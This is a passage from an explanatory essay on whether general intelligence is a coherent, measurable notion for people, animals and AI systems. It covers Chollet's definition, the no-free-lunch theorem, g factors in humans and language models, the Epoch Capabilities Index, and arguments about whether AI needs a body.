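Another approach is to state which problems count. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel does this by measuring intelligence relative to the environments a system is likely to meet, and Chollet (2019), in *On the measure of intelligence*, does it by fixing a scope of tasks. Two years after denying that general intelligence exists, Chollet proposed a test of a human-like form of "general fluid intelligence" that could compare AI systems fairly with people. In simplified form, his definition is:

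intelligence = average, over the tasks in scope, of value × difficulty / (priors + experience)

"Value" is how much the task matters, and "difficulty" is how far it goes beyond what the system has already practised. "Priors" are the knowledge the system starts with, and "experience" is what it has learned from since. Suppose two systems reach the same standard at a task with a value of 1 and a difficulty of 12, and both start with 2 units of relevant knowledge. One needs 4 units of experience and scores (1 × 12)/(2 + 4) = 2. The other needs 22 units and scores (1 × 12)/(2 + 22) = 0.5.

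Legg and Hutter don't count priors this way. They say they don't care whether an agent succeeds through a clever algorithm or an absurdly large look-up table, as long as it succeeds in many environments. Under Chollet's definition, the answers in the table count as prior knowledge, so the table gets little or no credit for them.

*Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* (2022) compares intelligence with physical fitness to explain the need for a scope. Fitness seems to be real, since the writer has no doubt that the basketball player LeBron James would be better than him at juggling if both practised for a day. But if fitness meant average performance at a random place in the solar system, every human would score zero, because people can't do anything in outer space. In much the same way, the equal-weight average in the no-free-lunch theorem makes all learners equal by including a vast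 number of problems on which none of them could do anything useful.

Chollet therefore changed his view less than it seems. In 2019 he still denied that any mind is good at everything, but he called a mind "general" if it learned efficiently across a stated range of tasks.

### Simplicity in real data

A stated range of tasks might still have so little in common that each needed its own kind of learner. Goldblum and colleagues tested this by looking for patterns that real problems share. They trained neural networks on sets of labelled images and tables, and used the networks' predictions to store most of the sets of labels in much less space than a plain list would take. This would be next to impossible if every possible labelling were equally likely, as in the theorem's equal-weight average, because at most one random file in 500 million can be made even 30 bits shorter.

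They also took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and turned each row into a small picture, with one pixel per column. Then they trained a network designed for photographs on these pictures. The design relies on neighbouring pixels being related, which wasn't true here. The network still made good predictions about rows it hadn't seen, and its bias towards simple solutions was enough to explain most of this success.

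Another experiment measured the probability GPT-3 assigned to number sequences generated by short arithmetical formulas. This probability fell exponentially as the length of the shortest formula for a sequence increased. GPT-3 could have learned this bias from its training text, but untrained versions of GPT-2, with random weights, also produced repetitive sequences far more often than complicated ones.

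Goldblum and colleagues calculate that a program could choose a suitable method for each new problem, although people sometimes infer from the theorem that an expert has to do it. If the program compared 100 million methods on 20,000 test cases and picked the best, there would be a 99 per cent chance that the chosen method's error rate on new cases was within 3.4 percentage points of its error rate on the test cases.

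These results give an empirical reason for preferring simple explanations, at least for the kinds of data in the experiments. But people usually collect data where they expect to find a pattern, so these datasets may be more regular than the world as a whole. A learner with a general preference for simplicity may also need far more examples than one whose assumptions exactly fit the task, just as Laplace's rule needs many flips to reach the estimate that the 73 per cent predictor starts with. And networks don't find every simple pattern. Goldblum and colleagues cite later work from 2024 in which transformers failed at simple recursive problems, where the solution to a problem contains solutions to smaller versions of it.

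The theorem doesn't rule out general intelligence in any sense that people usually care about. It rules out a learner that beats the others on an equal-weight average of all possible problems, but as AISafety.info points out, an AGI only has to perform well in our universe. The theorem does establish that a learner can beat chance on new cases only if it has an inductive bias that suits the problems it meets. This applies equally to a person and to a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, so the theorem gives no advantage to specialists. It also leaves open how a learner gets a suitable bias, which could come from its designers, evolution, data or acting in the world.

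## Whether minds can be ranked by generality

Even if Kelly is right that no single scale ranks all minds, some minds can still be clearly compared, as scores out of 100 on four tasks show.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average with equal weights | Average with weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind A | 90 | 90 | 20 | 10 | 52.5 | 75 |
| Mind B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
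| Mind C | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

B is better than C at every task, so B ranks higher under any weights. The order of A and B depends on the weights. B ranks higher if all four tasks count equally, but A ranks higher if tasks 1 and 2 together carry more than 60 per cent of the total and tasks 3 and 4 have equal weights. Someone might have a good reason to give the first two tasks 80 per cent of the weight, or 30, but that reason would have to come from something other than the scores.

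The ranking also depends on how people divide the tasks. Suppose task 1 is mathematics and someone splits it into algebra, geometry and probability, with A scoring 90 and B scoring 60 on each. With the resulting six tasks weighted equally, A averages 65 and B still averages 60.

These averages also mix a mind's skill with its breadth. To measure breadth alone, we could count the tasks on which each mind reaches a pass mark. If the pass mark is 50, B and C pass all four tasks and A passes two. If it is 70, A still passes two but B passes none. So whether B is broader than A depends on the pass mark.

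How often one mind beats another at every task depends on how strongly abilities correlate. If abilities were unrelated, and each task were like a coin flip between two evenly matched minds, one of them would win all of four tasks one time in eight, and all of 20 tasks about one time in 500,000. If minds that do well at one task usually do well at others, one mind will win every task much more often. Even when neither does, different ways of weighting the tasks will tend to give similar rankings. Whether minds can be ranked is therefore partly an empirical question about correlations.

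### The evidence from people

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed the correlations between mental tests that g summarises. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold and have found it in many populations with many sets of tests. A common way to measure its strength is to find the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variance, a measure of how much people's scores differ. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that this sum usually captures 40 to 60 per cent of the variance. For example, if ten tests all correlated with each other at 0.4, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the sum would capture 46 per cent.

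The choice of tests makes little difference to how people rank. Krakauer cites research in which g factors from independently constructed sets of tests correlated at more than 0.95, so someone who ranked high on one would almost always rank high on another. The g factor also predicts educational attainment, job performance and health. Different researchers working separately would therefore rank humans in much the same order, which is roughly what we should require of a ranking that isn't arbitrary.

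However, g ranks people by overall score, not by breadth, and about half the variance in test scores lies outside it. Two people with the same g can have quite different strengths. The psychologist Robert Sternberg objected that g puts too much emphasis on analytical reasoning and too little on creative and practical thinking. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite another psychologist, Howard Gardner, for the view that people's intellectual skills correlate poorly. That is hard to reconcile with the results of ordinary mental tests, but Gardner's list of intelligences includes music and bodily movement, which those tests mostly leave out.

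### Three explanations of g

The traditional explanation is that people differ in one underlying ability that affects how they do on every test. In their *Guest Editors’ Introduction to The Special Issue “Network Psychometrics in Action”*, Marsman and Rhemtulla (2022) describe it as a stable trait that nobody can observe directly. Spearman thought of it as mental energy, and later researchers suggested processing speed or a particular brain network.

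The correlations could also arise without any such ability if different abilities help each other grow, as van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues argued in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006). For example, knowing more words helps a child follow more complicated reasoning, and reasoning well helps the child work out what new words mean. The model adapts equations from ecology. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) describes each ability in the model as growing partly by itself and partly because the others grow.

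In a simplified version, vocabulary and reasoning each end up at a personal limit plus a quarter of the other's final level. Ann and Ben both have a limit of 30 for reasoning, but Ann's limit for vocabulary is 30 and Ben's is 75. Ann ends up at 40 on both. Ben ends up at 88 for vocabulary and 52 for reasoning, because his larger vocabulary has raised his reasoning. If the two limits varied independently and by similar amounts across a population, people's final levels would correlate at about 0.47.

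Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, offer a third explanation, that each test uses several mental processes and different tests use some of the same ones. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, say that the widely shared processes control attention. Burgoyne (2022) explains that only similar tests also share more specialised processes, which is why two vocabulary tests correlate more strongly than a vocabulary test and a mental arithmetic test.

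Such overlap can produce a strong factor even if no process is used in every test. Suppose there are three tests, one using memory and attention, another attention and imagery, and the third memory and imagery. If the three processes vary independently and count equally, every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, and one factor captures two-thirds of the variance. Kovacs and Conway (2019) conclude that IQ is an index of specific abilities. It would then summarise those abilities without causing them, much as a price index summarises the prices of bread and fuel.

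Some direct evidence supports mutual reinforcement. Kievit and colleagues (2017), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, tested 785 people aged 14 to 25 and retested 566 of them about a year and a half later. People with larger vocabularies improved more at reasoning, and people who reasoned better gained more vocabulary. The other accounts the researchers compared do not predict this. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, found the same in 227 children aged six to eight. Mutual reinforcement is therefore probably at least part of the explanation. But these results cover only two abilities, and people could also differ in a common ability.

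### What a factor across people can't show

Whichever explanation is right, g describes only differences between people, so it can't show whether any of them has a general mechanism. If everyone in a town had identical brains and upbringings and could learn anything from plumbing to law, their test scores would differ only by luck. The town would have no g factor, even though each resident would have as much general intelligence as any human.

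Suppose companies with different budgets made household robots that had a separate program for every task. If the richer companies wrote better programs for everything, the robots' scores on different tasks would correlate strongly, and a researcher would find a large general factor even though nothing inside any of the robots was general.

The comparison between humans and chimpanzees therefore doesn't depend on g. It would be equally good evidence of human generality if all humans scored the same. A strong g among humans also doesn't guarantee that every person has broad abilities, because the population can still include a few extreme specialists.

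### Clever mice and clever species

Researchers have looked for a g factor within animal species and for a similar factor, which they call G, across species. In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021), Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Judith Burkart and colleagues as part of the evidence that some animals have something like general intelligence. Krakauer cites a 2003 study that reported g in mice.

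Critics question this evidence partly because researchers usually test few animals on a narrow set of tasks. Researchers also avoid tasks that nearly all animals would pass or nearly all would fail, because these reveal no differences between individuals. Something other than intelligence might also produce the correlations. A bold or hungry mouse, for example, might do better at every task with a food reward.

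Even good evidence of g within a species wouldn't show how to rank species. The mice in an experiment have similar bodies, senses and needs, so one set of tasks can be fair to all of them. It's much harder to find tasks that are fair to both a mouse and an octopus. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that species often do very well at what their way of life requires and poorly at much else. If so, many pairs of species will resemble A and B in the table, and their order will depend on the weights.

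### One large factor in AI models

Researchers have run the same kind of analysis on language models, with each model in place of a person and each benchmark (a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule) in place of a mental test. Two early studies had conflicting results. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) reports that Burnell and colleagues studied 29 models on 34 tasks in 2023 and found three factors, which they called language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. Their statistical model fitted the data poorly, perhaps because they had so few language models. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac studied 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found a general factor that accounted for about 66 per cent of the variance.

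The *ADELE technical blog* treats the disagreement as a sign that such studies need tests covering most of the relevant abilities, and adds that the right tests for AI may differ from those for people.

Later research has mostly found one large factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks, and one factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models, and among the 19 with complete results on five benchmarks, one factor accounted for 90 per cent of the variance. Kearns analysed 4,395 models on 19 reasoning and language tasks and at first found a factor that accounted for 72 per cent of the shared variance, which excludes variance specific to a single task.

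These percentages are higher than those usually found in people, but that doesn't mean language models have more general intelligence. The models in Krakauer's sample differ enormously, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to the much later DeepSeek R1. If a psychologist tested a group that included both toddlers and professors, g would probably account for more of the variance than it does among adults alone.

*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found that the factor accounted for almost all the differences between models on two benchmarks that cover a wide range of subjects, but for less of the differences on benchmarks that test mathematics, multi-step reasoning and following instructions.

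Krakauer thinks the general factor may be weakening. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92 per cent of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80 per cent among seven from the following months, and 64 per cent among four later ones, released after developers had begun to train models to reason at length before answering. He concludes that AI is becoming more diverse and isn't heading towards AGI.

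Four models are far too few to establish such a trend, and Krakauer calls the statistics provisional. More importantly, a weaker factor needn't mean that any model has become narrower. If all the models did well at almost everything, they would differ only slightly, like the people in the imaginary town, and those differences might have no common pattern.

He also reports that after he subtracted the general factor from the five-benchmark data, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, which he takes as evidence of specialisation beneath the general factor. The average correlation was −0.24, but most of that follows from arithmetic. The five benchmarks count almost equally towards the factor, so each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero. If those scores vary by similar amounts, their average correlation must be about −0.25. The pattern may still be informative,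 since the remaining scores for difficult mathematics and difficult science rose and fell together.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index and what it leaves out

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from dozens of benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Models are rarely tested on all the same benchmarks, so Epoch estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the results of models tested on several. It then fits an S-shaped curve that relates a model's index to its expected score on a benchmark. The scale has no maximum. Epoch set it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

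Such an index makes sense only if different benchmarks rank models in broadly similar orders. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings from pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 when the two benchmarks came from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. With correlations this high, most sensible ways of weighting the benchmarks would probably put the models in a similar order. The correlations are high partly because the comparison includes both old and new models, and a model from 2019 would score lower than one from 2025 on almost any benchmark. Models released within the same few months may be harder to rank.

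Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) looks at what the single score misses. The largest component accounted for only about half the variance, much less than in Krakauer's data, possibly because Epoch's benchmarks are more varied. A second, much smaller component was borderline statistically significant. Models scored high on it if they did well at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer to complete a job, and poorly at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this second component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Two models with the same index could therefore suit different jobs.

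The index may also give a low score to a system that is excellent in one specialised field. That's reasonable for a measure of general capability, but the score doesn't measure how useful the system is. Equal steps on the scale also don't necessarily represent equal improvements. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a forum post, points out that the size of each step depends on modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ. This is a problem for measuring how fast AI is improving, but it doesn't change the order of the models.

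### Whether scale and shared training data produce the factor

Benchmark scores might rise together just because later models are bigger and more expensive. Krakauer tested part of this idea by subtracting the average improvement over time from each benchmark. The factor still captured 77 per cent of the variance, down from 90 per cent. Kearns adjusted for the number of parameters in each model, and the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Release date and parameter count therefore account for some of the pattern. The rest could still come from scale, because neither researcher adjusted for the data or computing power that went into each model.

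Kearns goes further and calls the general factor illusory, a stand-in for model size. An analysis that included size and modelled scores as rising along an S-shaped curve produced two large factors, with 41 and 36 per cent of the shared variance. But an analysis with the same curve and without size gave almost the same result, 41 and 37 per cent. So the choice of curve, rather than the inclusion of size, seems to have split the factor. Kearns also allowed the factors to correlate. If they do, there might still be a general factor above them, as in the standard hierarchy of human abilities.

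Differences in training data are another possible cause. Developers train language models on much the same internet text, and data that every model has can't explain why some do better than others. But some developers use more of it or clean it more carefully, which could raise scores on many benchmarks at once. Developers also train with well-known benchmarks in mind, and a company that prepares its models for mathematics tests probably prepares them for coding tests too.

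Epoch AI's post describes two possible worlds that would produce roughly the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one ability underlies success at all these tasks, so developers who improve it improve performance on every task. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers pay to improve each one, much like the companies that make the imaginary robots.

The post gives evidence on each side. Early language models trained only to predict ordinary web text began beating specialised programs at many language tasks, which fits the deep world. On the other hand, Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and its Claude models didn't turn out to be exceptional at advanced mathematics, though the post treats this as only weak evidence. Developers are also spending heavily on training data for particular industries, which they would have less reason to do if every ability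 came along with the others.

One test would be to find an unusual benchmark that no developer had prepared for and see whether scores on it correlated with scores on the rest. As the post admits, outsiders can't easily tell what is unusual for a model because they don't know what was in its training data. Researchers might learn more by training one copy of a model on mathematics and another on an equal amount of unrelated material, then comparing the two at law, coding and planning.

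Which explanation is correct doesn't matter when choosing between models for the tasks in the benchmarks, but it does matter for tasks that nobody has trained them on. A high benchmark score is a good reason to expect a model to cope with those tasks in the deep world, and a much weaker one in the contingent world.

### Separating generality from capability

Factor analysis needs a whole group of minds. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues wanted a measure of generality that could apply to a single person, animal or machine, and that wouldn't change when somebody added other systems to the comparison. They start by giving every task a difficulty, h, and recording the proportion of tasks the system solves at each level, ψ(h). On their definition, a fully general system solves every task up to some difficulty, however low. They then calculate:

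capability: Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

spread: S = √(2M − Ψ²), where M = ∫ h ψ(h) dh

generality = 1 / S

Capability is the area under the curve of success against difficulty. M is larger when more of the successes come from difficult tasks. So if two systems have the same capability, the one that solves more easy tasks and fewer hard ones has less spread and more generality. Here are four imaginary systems facing tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10.

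| What the system solves | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to difficulty 5, nothing above | 5 | 0 | Infinite |
| Everything up to 4, half the tasks from 4 to 6, nothing above | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Half the tasks at every difficulty up to 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Everything up to difficulty 2, nothing above | 2 | 0 | Infinite |

For the system that solves half of everything, Ψ is 0.5 × 10 = 5, M is 0.5 × 50 = 25 and S is √(50 − 25) = 5. This system might be a specialist that knows half the subjects perfectly and the others not at all. The system in the last row is weak but perfectly general, like an assistant that can do all sorts of simple errands but nothing harder.

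Perfectly general systems, those with a spread of zero, can always be ranked because the more capable of any two solves everything the other solves, just as B beats C at every task. Systems with a larger spread may have to be compared task by task.

The researchers tried the measure on several groups, including 48 people and 12 computer programs that had to complete series of letters. Two programs built around regular arithmetic steps were highly capable but less general than most of the people, because they solved some difficult series and failed at easy ones with a different pattern. In another test, 496 people solved mazes. No single factor accounted for more than 12.3 per cent of the variance, yet some individuals were very general. So a person can be general in this sense even when the group has no strong general factor.

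But the result depends on the measure of difficulty. When the researchers compared 419 programs that sorted iris flowers into species, the most capable was a neural network by one measure and a simpler statistical method by another. The most general program also changed. Choosing a measure is even harder when the minds are very different, because multiplying long numbers is easy for a computer and hard for a person, while recognising a friend's face was for decades easy for a person and hard for a computer. The problem resembles the choice of a reference machine in Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence.

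The measure also does not reflect how wide the set of tasks is. The researchers calculate it for programs at two computer chess championships, using each opponent's final score as the difficulty. A program that beat every weaker opponent and lost to every stronger one would count as highly general, even if it could only play chess. The measure captures only how evenly a system covers whatever range of tasks somebody has chosen.

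### Strange intelligence

To give a system one score for how well it achieves goals in different environments, someone would have to sort all possible goals and environments into types and decide how much each type counts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think nobody can do this without being arbitrary. One formula might produce a score of 3.56, but another would be about as plausible and produce a very different one.

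Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect this problem to be worse for AI than for people, because we are familiar with human intelligence and have a good idea of which human abilities go together. They call AI "strange intelligence" because it can combine superhuman ability with errors that few people would make, sometimes at the same kind of task. For example, small changes to an image can lead a program to confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle. They cite research in which programs that made such errors were responding consistently to features of the images that people can't see, though critics often take the errors as proof that the programs understand nothing. Optical illusions fool people too, and we don't conclude from them that humans lack general intelligence.

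Many unrelated mistakes, unlike a single bizarre one, would suggest that the system is narrower than its successes imply.

Their case against a single number is stronger for some comparisons than for others. They say a single scale loses more information when abilities correlate weakly. Among current language models, benchmark scores correlate fairly strongly, so Epoch's index loses less than their argument might suggest. But the benchmarks cover only a small selection of tasks that people thought worth testing. Comparing a language model with a person is more like comparing A with B, and which ranks higher may depend on whether the list of tasks includes cooking or remembering a lesson a year later. Even then, almost any reasonable list would put both ahead of a chess program.

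The lack of a single scale doesn't rule out superintelligence either. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". Such a mind would rank above us under nearly any weights, much as B ranks above C. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think AI will more likely keep some weaknesses that humans don't have, but they base this on how differently machines and brains work, not on intelligence having many dimensions.

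## Whether the need for physical interaction follows from task-relative intelligence

Even if a system is intelligent only with respect to stated tasks, it does not follow that an AI must learn those tasks in the physical world, where people mostly do them. The task-relative view defines competence without specifying how a system must acquire it. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026), a recent version of this view, judges an agent relative to an explicit distribution of tasks, a way of scoring performance and a budget of resources. An agent could meet that standard whether it learned through a body, from books or from its designers.

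So anyone who argues that AI needs a body because intelligence is task-relative has to add a premise. Rao added one about experience. Someone who cares only about what an AI can do might instead appeal to inductive bias, a lack of transfer between tasks or the limits of computing power.

### Where a suitable bias could come from

The argument from inductive bias goes like this:

1. A learner does well on new cases only if its inductive bias suits the problems it meets.
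2. A useful AI has to deal with problems from our world.
3. Only acting in the physical world can give a learner a bias that suits our world.
4. Therefore, a useful AI must develop by acting in the physical world.

The no-free-lunch theorem supports premise 1. *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) proves a similar result for a finite version of Legg and Hutter's measure. Premise 2 is reasonable too.

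Premise 3 is false as it stands. A foal can stand within hours of birth, with little practice, because it inherited a suitable brain and body from ancestors that had to cope with gravity. An engineer can write the law of falling bodies into a program that has never interacted with a physical object. Information about the world has to come from the world somehow, but it can reach an AI through its designers, text, or video that other people recorded. How much information reaches it by each route is an empirical question.

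A body also wouldn't give a machine every bias that people have. Goertzel (2004), in *Post-Embodied AI*, discusses the computer scientist Eric Baum's argument that evolution predisposed humans to notice certain kinds of patterns, including patterns in language. A machine without this predisposition would be at a severe disadvantage in learning to talk, even with an accurate copy of a human body. Baum concluded that AGI would have to wait until neuroscientists could read these biases out of the brain. Language models have since learned grammar without that help, though from far more words than a child hears.

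### A theorem about world models

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals in an environment must have learned a model of how that environment works. This result may seem to support premise 3.

Their environments have a finite number of states. The agent can always see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other, and the probability that an action in one state leads to another never changes. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as fetching a fuse, reaching a machine and then repairing it. It can also offer alternatives, as in the paper's example of a robot that can either repair a faulty machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The agent has a maximum failure rate, δ. If δ is 0.1, its chance of achieving each goal is at least 90 per cent of the best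 possible agent's chance.

The proof works by giving the agent choices and watching what it does. Suppose a stiff lever opens a door 70 per cent of the time, and we want to learn this from the agent. We tell it to press either a red or a green button and then pull the lever ten times. If it presses red, it succeeds when the door opens at most six times. If it presses green, it succeeds when the door opens more than six times. The chance of at most six openings is about 35 per cent, so a perfect agent presses green. If we raise the limit from six to seven, the chance of success with red rises to about 62 per cent, and the agent presses red. From this switch we can infer that the lever works about seven times in ten, without looking inside the agent.

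If the true probability is P, the error in an estimate obtained this way is limited:

error ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For example, if P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 for an agent that can handle sequences of 101 subgoals, and 0.0075 for one that can handle 10,001. An agent that only has to choose its next step well doesn't need such a model.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see the whole state, and to agents that act partly at random if their failure rate is below one half. So an agent can't avoid learning about its environment by acting partly at random.

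The theorem counts against Brooks's idea that a robot needs little internal modelling, at least for robots with long-term goals. But it doesn't support premise 3, because it doesn't cover how the agent got its model. Richens and colleagues stress that their result holds regardless of the details of training. They tested it on an agent that learned from a record of random moves in a small artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, but the model they recovered from its choices was still accurate on average.

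The environment also doesn't have to be physical. It could be a set of linked web pages, if it met the assumptions. The researchers add that some environments are too complex or unpredictable to model in advance, so an agent there will have to learn some things through interaction, and can learn them no faster than it can interact. That is a good argument for interaction in a new factory, but it applies equally to an online market.

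### What follows if nothing transfers

The argument from transfer starts with the idea that separate tasks need separate skills:

1. There is no general capacity for learning, so skill at one task doesn't carry over to others.
2. Therefore, an AI can become good at a physical task only by practising that task in the physical world.
3. Therefore, an AI must develop by acting in the physical world.

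The conclusion is too broad, because premise 2 shows at most that an AI needs physical practice for physical tasks. *Some Requirements for Human-like Robots* (2009) makes a related complaint about research on embodiment. It is a tautology that a robot that perceives and acts in the world must have a body, but people often combine this with false premises, such as that all thinking is about sensing and moving.

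The argument counts against the claim that every AI needs a body. If nothing transfers between tasks, a robot gets no better at algebra from years of learning to walk and stack blocks. Brooks hoped that higher abilities would build on perception and movement, but that requires what a robot learns from moving around to help it with other things. If nothing transferred, even faithful simulations would be useless for learning physical skills, unless practising in a simulation counted as doing the same task. Someone who says that an AI needs the physical world "or a close replica" is therefore assuming some transfer.

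Premise 1 is too strong in any case. People who deny that there is a general capacity can still accept that riding a bicycle helps with riding a motorcycle, because the two tasks have something in common. If enough of the skill could come from related tasks, physical practice might be unnecessary even for some physical tasks.

The answer also depends on whether we count an agent's body as part of its intelligence. The forum post *disentangling competence and intelligence* points out that most agents could achieve far fewer of their goals if they lost their legs, and asks whether they would be less intelligent. It suggests that Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals really describes competence. Someone who accepts the task-relative view might reply that intelligence is competence at the stated tasks. But even then, a system could need a body to do a task,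 as in Wozniak's coffee test, without needing one to learn it.

### What computing power can't replace

People who make the argument from computing power want to show that an AI can't simply think its way to new abilities:

1. There is no common scale of intelligence, so adding computing power doesn't make a system more intelligent in general.
2. Therefore, computing power can't replace experience.
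3. The experience an AI needs is experience of the physical world.
4. Therefore, an AI must develop by acting in the physical world.

Premise 2 doesn't follow from premise 1. Even if intelligence has no common scale, more computing power could improve a system at each of a thousand tasks. Computing power can also produce experience, as it did when AlphaGo Zero played against itself.

Self-play works for Go because the rules settle everything that can happen. It can't help when the answer depends on a fact that the system doesn't have and can't work out. If a ring is in one of two identical boxes and nobody has recorded which, more computing power won't locate it. Even if a perfect scale of intelligence existed, a mind at the top of it would still have to open a box or ask someone to. Premise 2 is therefore partly right, but for a reason that has nothing to do with scales of intelligence.

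Premise 3 has the same problem as the argument from bias. A program can get the temperature of a freezer from a sensor, get the price of copper from a website, and test its own code by running it. The freezer and the copper are physical, but the program doesn't need a body near them. Running code also gives it new experience with a task that isn't physical.

### Theorems, laundry and a laboratory

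Whether an AI needs a body seems to depend on the task. An AI that proves theorems doesn't need one. A program called a proof checker can verify every step of a formal proof, so the AI can try steps and learn from its mistakes entirely on a computer. The bias it needs is a tendency to choose steps that are likely to lead to a proof, and existing proofs contain plenty of evidence about which steps those are. A machine may not need to picture objects and movements to reason about geometry, even if people do.

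Folding laundry requires some sort of arm, but an AI could learn much of what it needs before anyone connects one, for example from videos, simulations or recordings of people operating similar robots. Cloth is difficult because it bends in so many ways, and a video doesn't show how hard the fingers are gripping. Practice on real shirts will therefore probably help, and it may be necessary for a robot that has to fold whatever is in the basket. Researchers can test this claim about cloth, but it doesn't follow from intelligence being relative to tasks. An AI that only had to explain to a person how to fold a shirt would need much less practice.

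Only some of the tasks in a laboratory experiment require physical action. Suppose an AI is testing whether a new coating stops steel from rusting in salt water. It can choose the concentrations, work out how many samples to use and analyse the results without a body. But somebody or something has to put the steel in the water, because nobody knows yet whether the coating works. A technician could do this and send back photographs, and the AI could then request a different coating. The AI would be interacting with the physical world through the technician.

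This arrangement could miss things, such as an odd smell that an experienced chemist might notice but the technician didn't think to mention. If such details often mattered, the AI would do better with its own sensors, and perhaps its own robot so that it could look again immediately. Still, the experiment requires physical contact mainly because the answer isn't in any record, and it would require the same contact even if the AI had been designing experiments brilliantly for years.

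### Goertzel's measure and embodied communication

Goertzel has gone further than most in connecting a relative measure of intelligence to life in a body. Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, proposed a measure that he calls pragmatic general intelligence. Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, gives the formula, which in slightly simpler notation is:

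Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × τ(g, μ, |T|) × V(π, μ, g, T), added up over all environments μ, goals g and time intervals T

Here π is the agent and Π(π) is its score. ν(μ) is the weight of environment μ, and γ(g, μ) is the weight of goal g in that environment. |T| is the length of a time interval. τ is 1 if it makes sense to judge the goal over that length of time and 0 if it doesn't. For example, τ is 0 for gardening over ten seconds. V is the agent's expected total reward from pursuing the goal in that environment during that time.

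Suppose there are just two environments, a house and an office computer, with one goal and one sensible time interval in each. A robot scores 0.8 in the house and 0.3 on the computer, while a program without a body scores 0.1 and 0.9. If both environments have a weight of 0.5, the robot gets 0.55 and the program gets 0.5. If the house has a weight of 0.2 and the computer 0.8, the robot gets 0.4 and the program gets 0.74. Whether a body helps depends on the weights, and the formula doesn't require any particular ones.

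The measure is relative, but Goertzel doesn't conclude that generality is unreal. He defines an agent's intellectual breadth separately, using entropy to measure how evenly its success is spread across situations. An agent that does equally well in four equally weighted situations has a breadth of 2 bits, and one that succeeds in only one of them has a breadth of 0. In *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Monroe call a totally general intelligence a fiction, because any system with finite resources will be better at some things than at others. Humans, for instance, are much smarter in three-dimensional space than they would be in 17 dimensions.

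*Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2009) suggests choosing the weights for minds like ours using an "embodied communication prior", where a prior is a set of starting weights. Under this prior, something is simpler if it is easier to communicate within a community of embodied agents. For example, two people in a kitchen need only a few words and a glance to agree to put a cup behind the kettle. That makes it a simple goal by this standard, even though describing the same action as a list of muscle movements would take pages.

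By adding assumptions about what people communicate, Goertzel arrives at a mind with distinct but interacting systems for skills, facts, remembered experiences, attention and intentions. Goertzel and Monroe add the more general principle that a system with limited resources can show general intelligence in a complex environment only if its internal workings have many of the same large-scale patterns as the environment. For example, they think hierarchies are useful in the human brain because our part of the physical universe contains so many of them.

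If all this is right, an AI that has to live and talk with embodied creatures needs a mind whose structure suits that life. This argument is much better than the one from bias because it identifies which features of the world matter and what sort of mind would fit them. But it describes the mind that is needed, and engineers might be able to build such a mind directly. Goertzel himself describes designing his system, OpenCog, as specialising it by hand. And if the task is proving theorems, there is no obvious reason to weight goals by how easily people in a kitchen can communicate them. Goertzel and Monroe admit that this kind of measure always depends on who defines complexity.

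### Learning with a body and without one

Goertzel had already said in 2004 that a body is valuable for AGI but not necessary. He distinguished "pure" embodiment, in which an AI knows only what it learns through its body, from "impure" embodiment, in which it also has other sources of knowledge. He preferred the impure kind. He planned to give the AI a body in one or more real or simulated worlds, talk to it about all sorts of things, including what it saw and did there, and supply it with as much prepared knowledge as possible.

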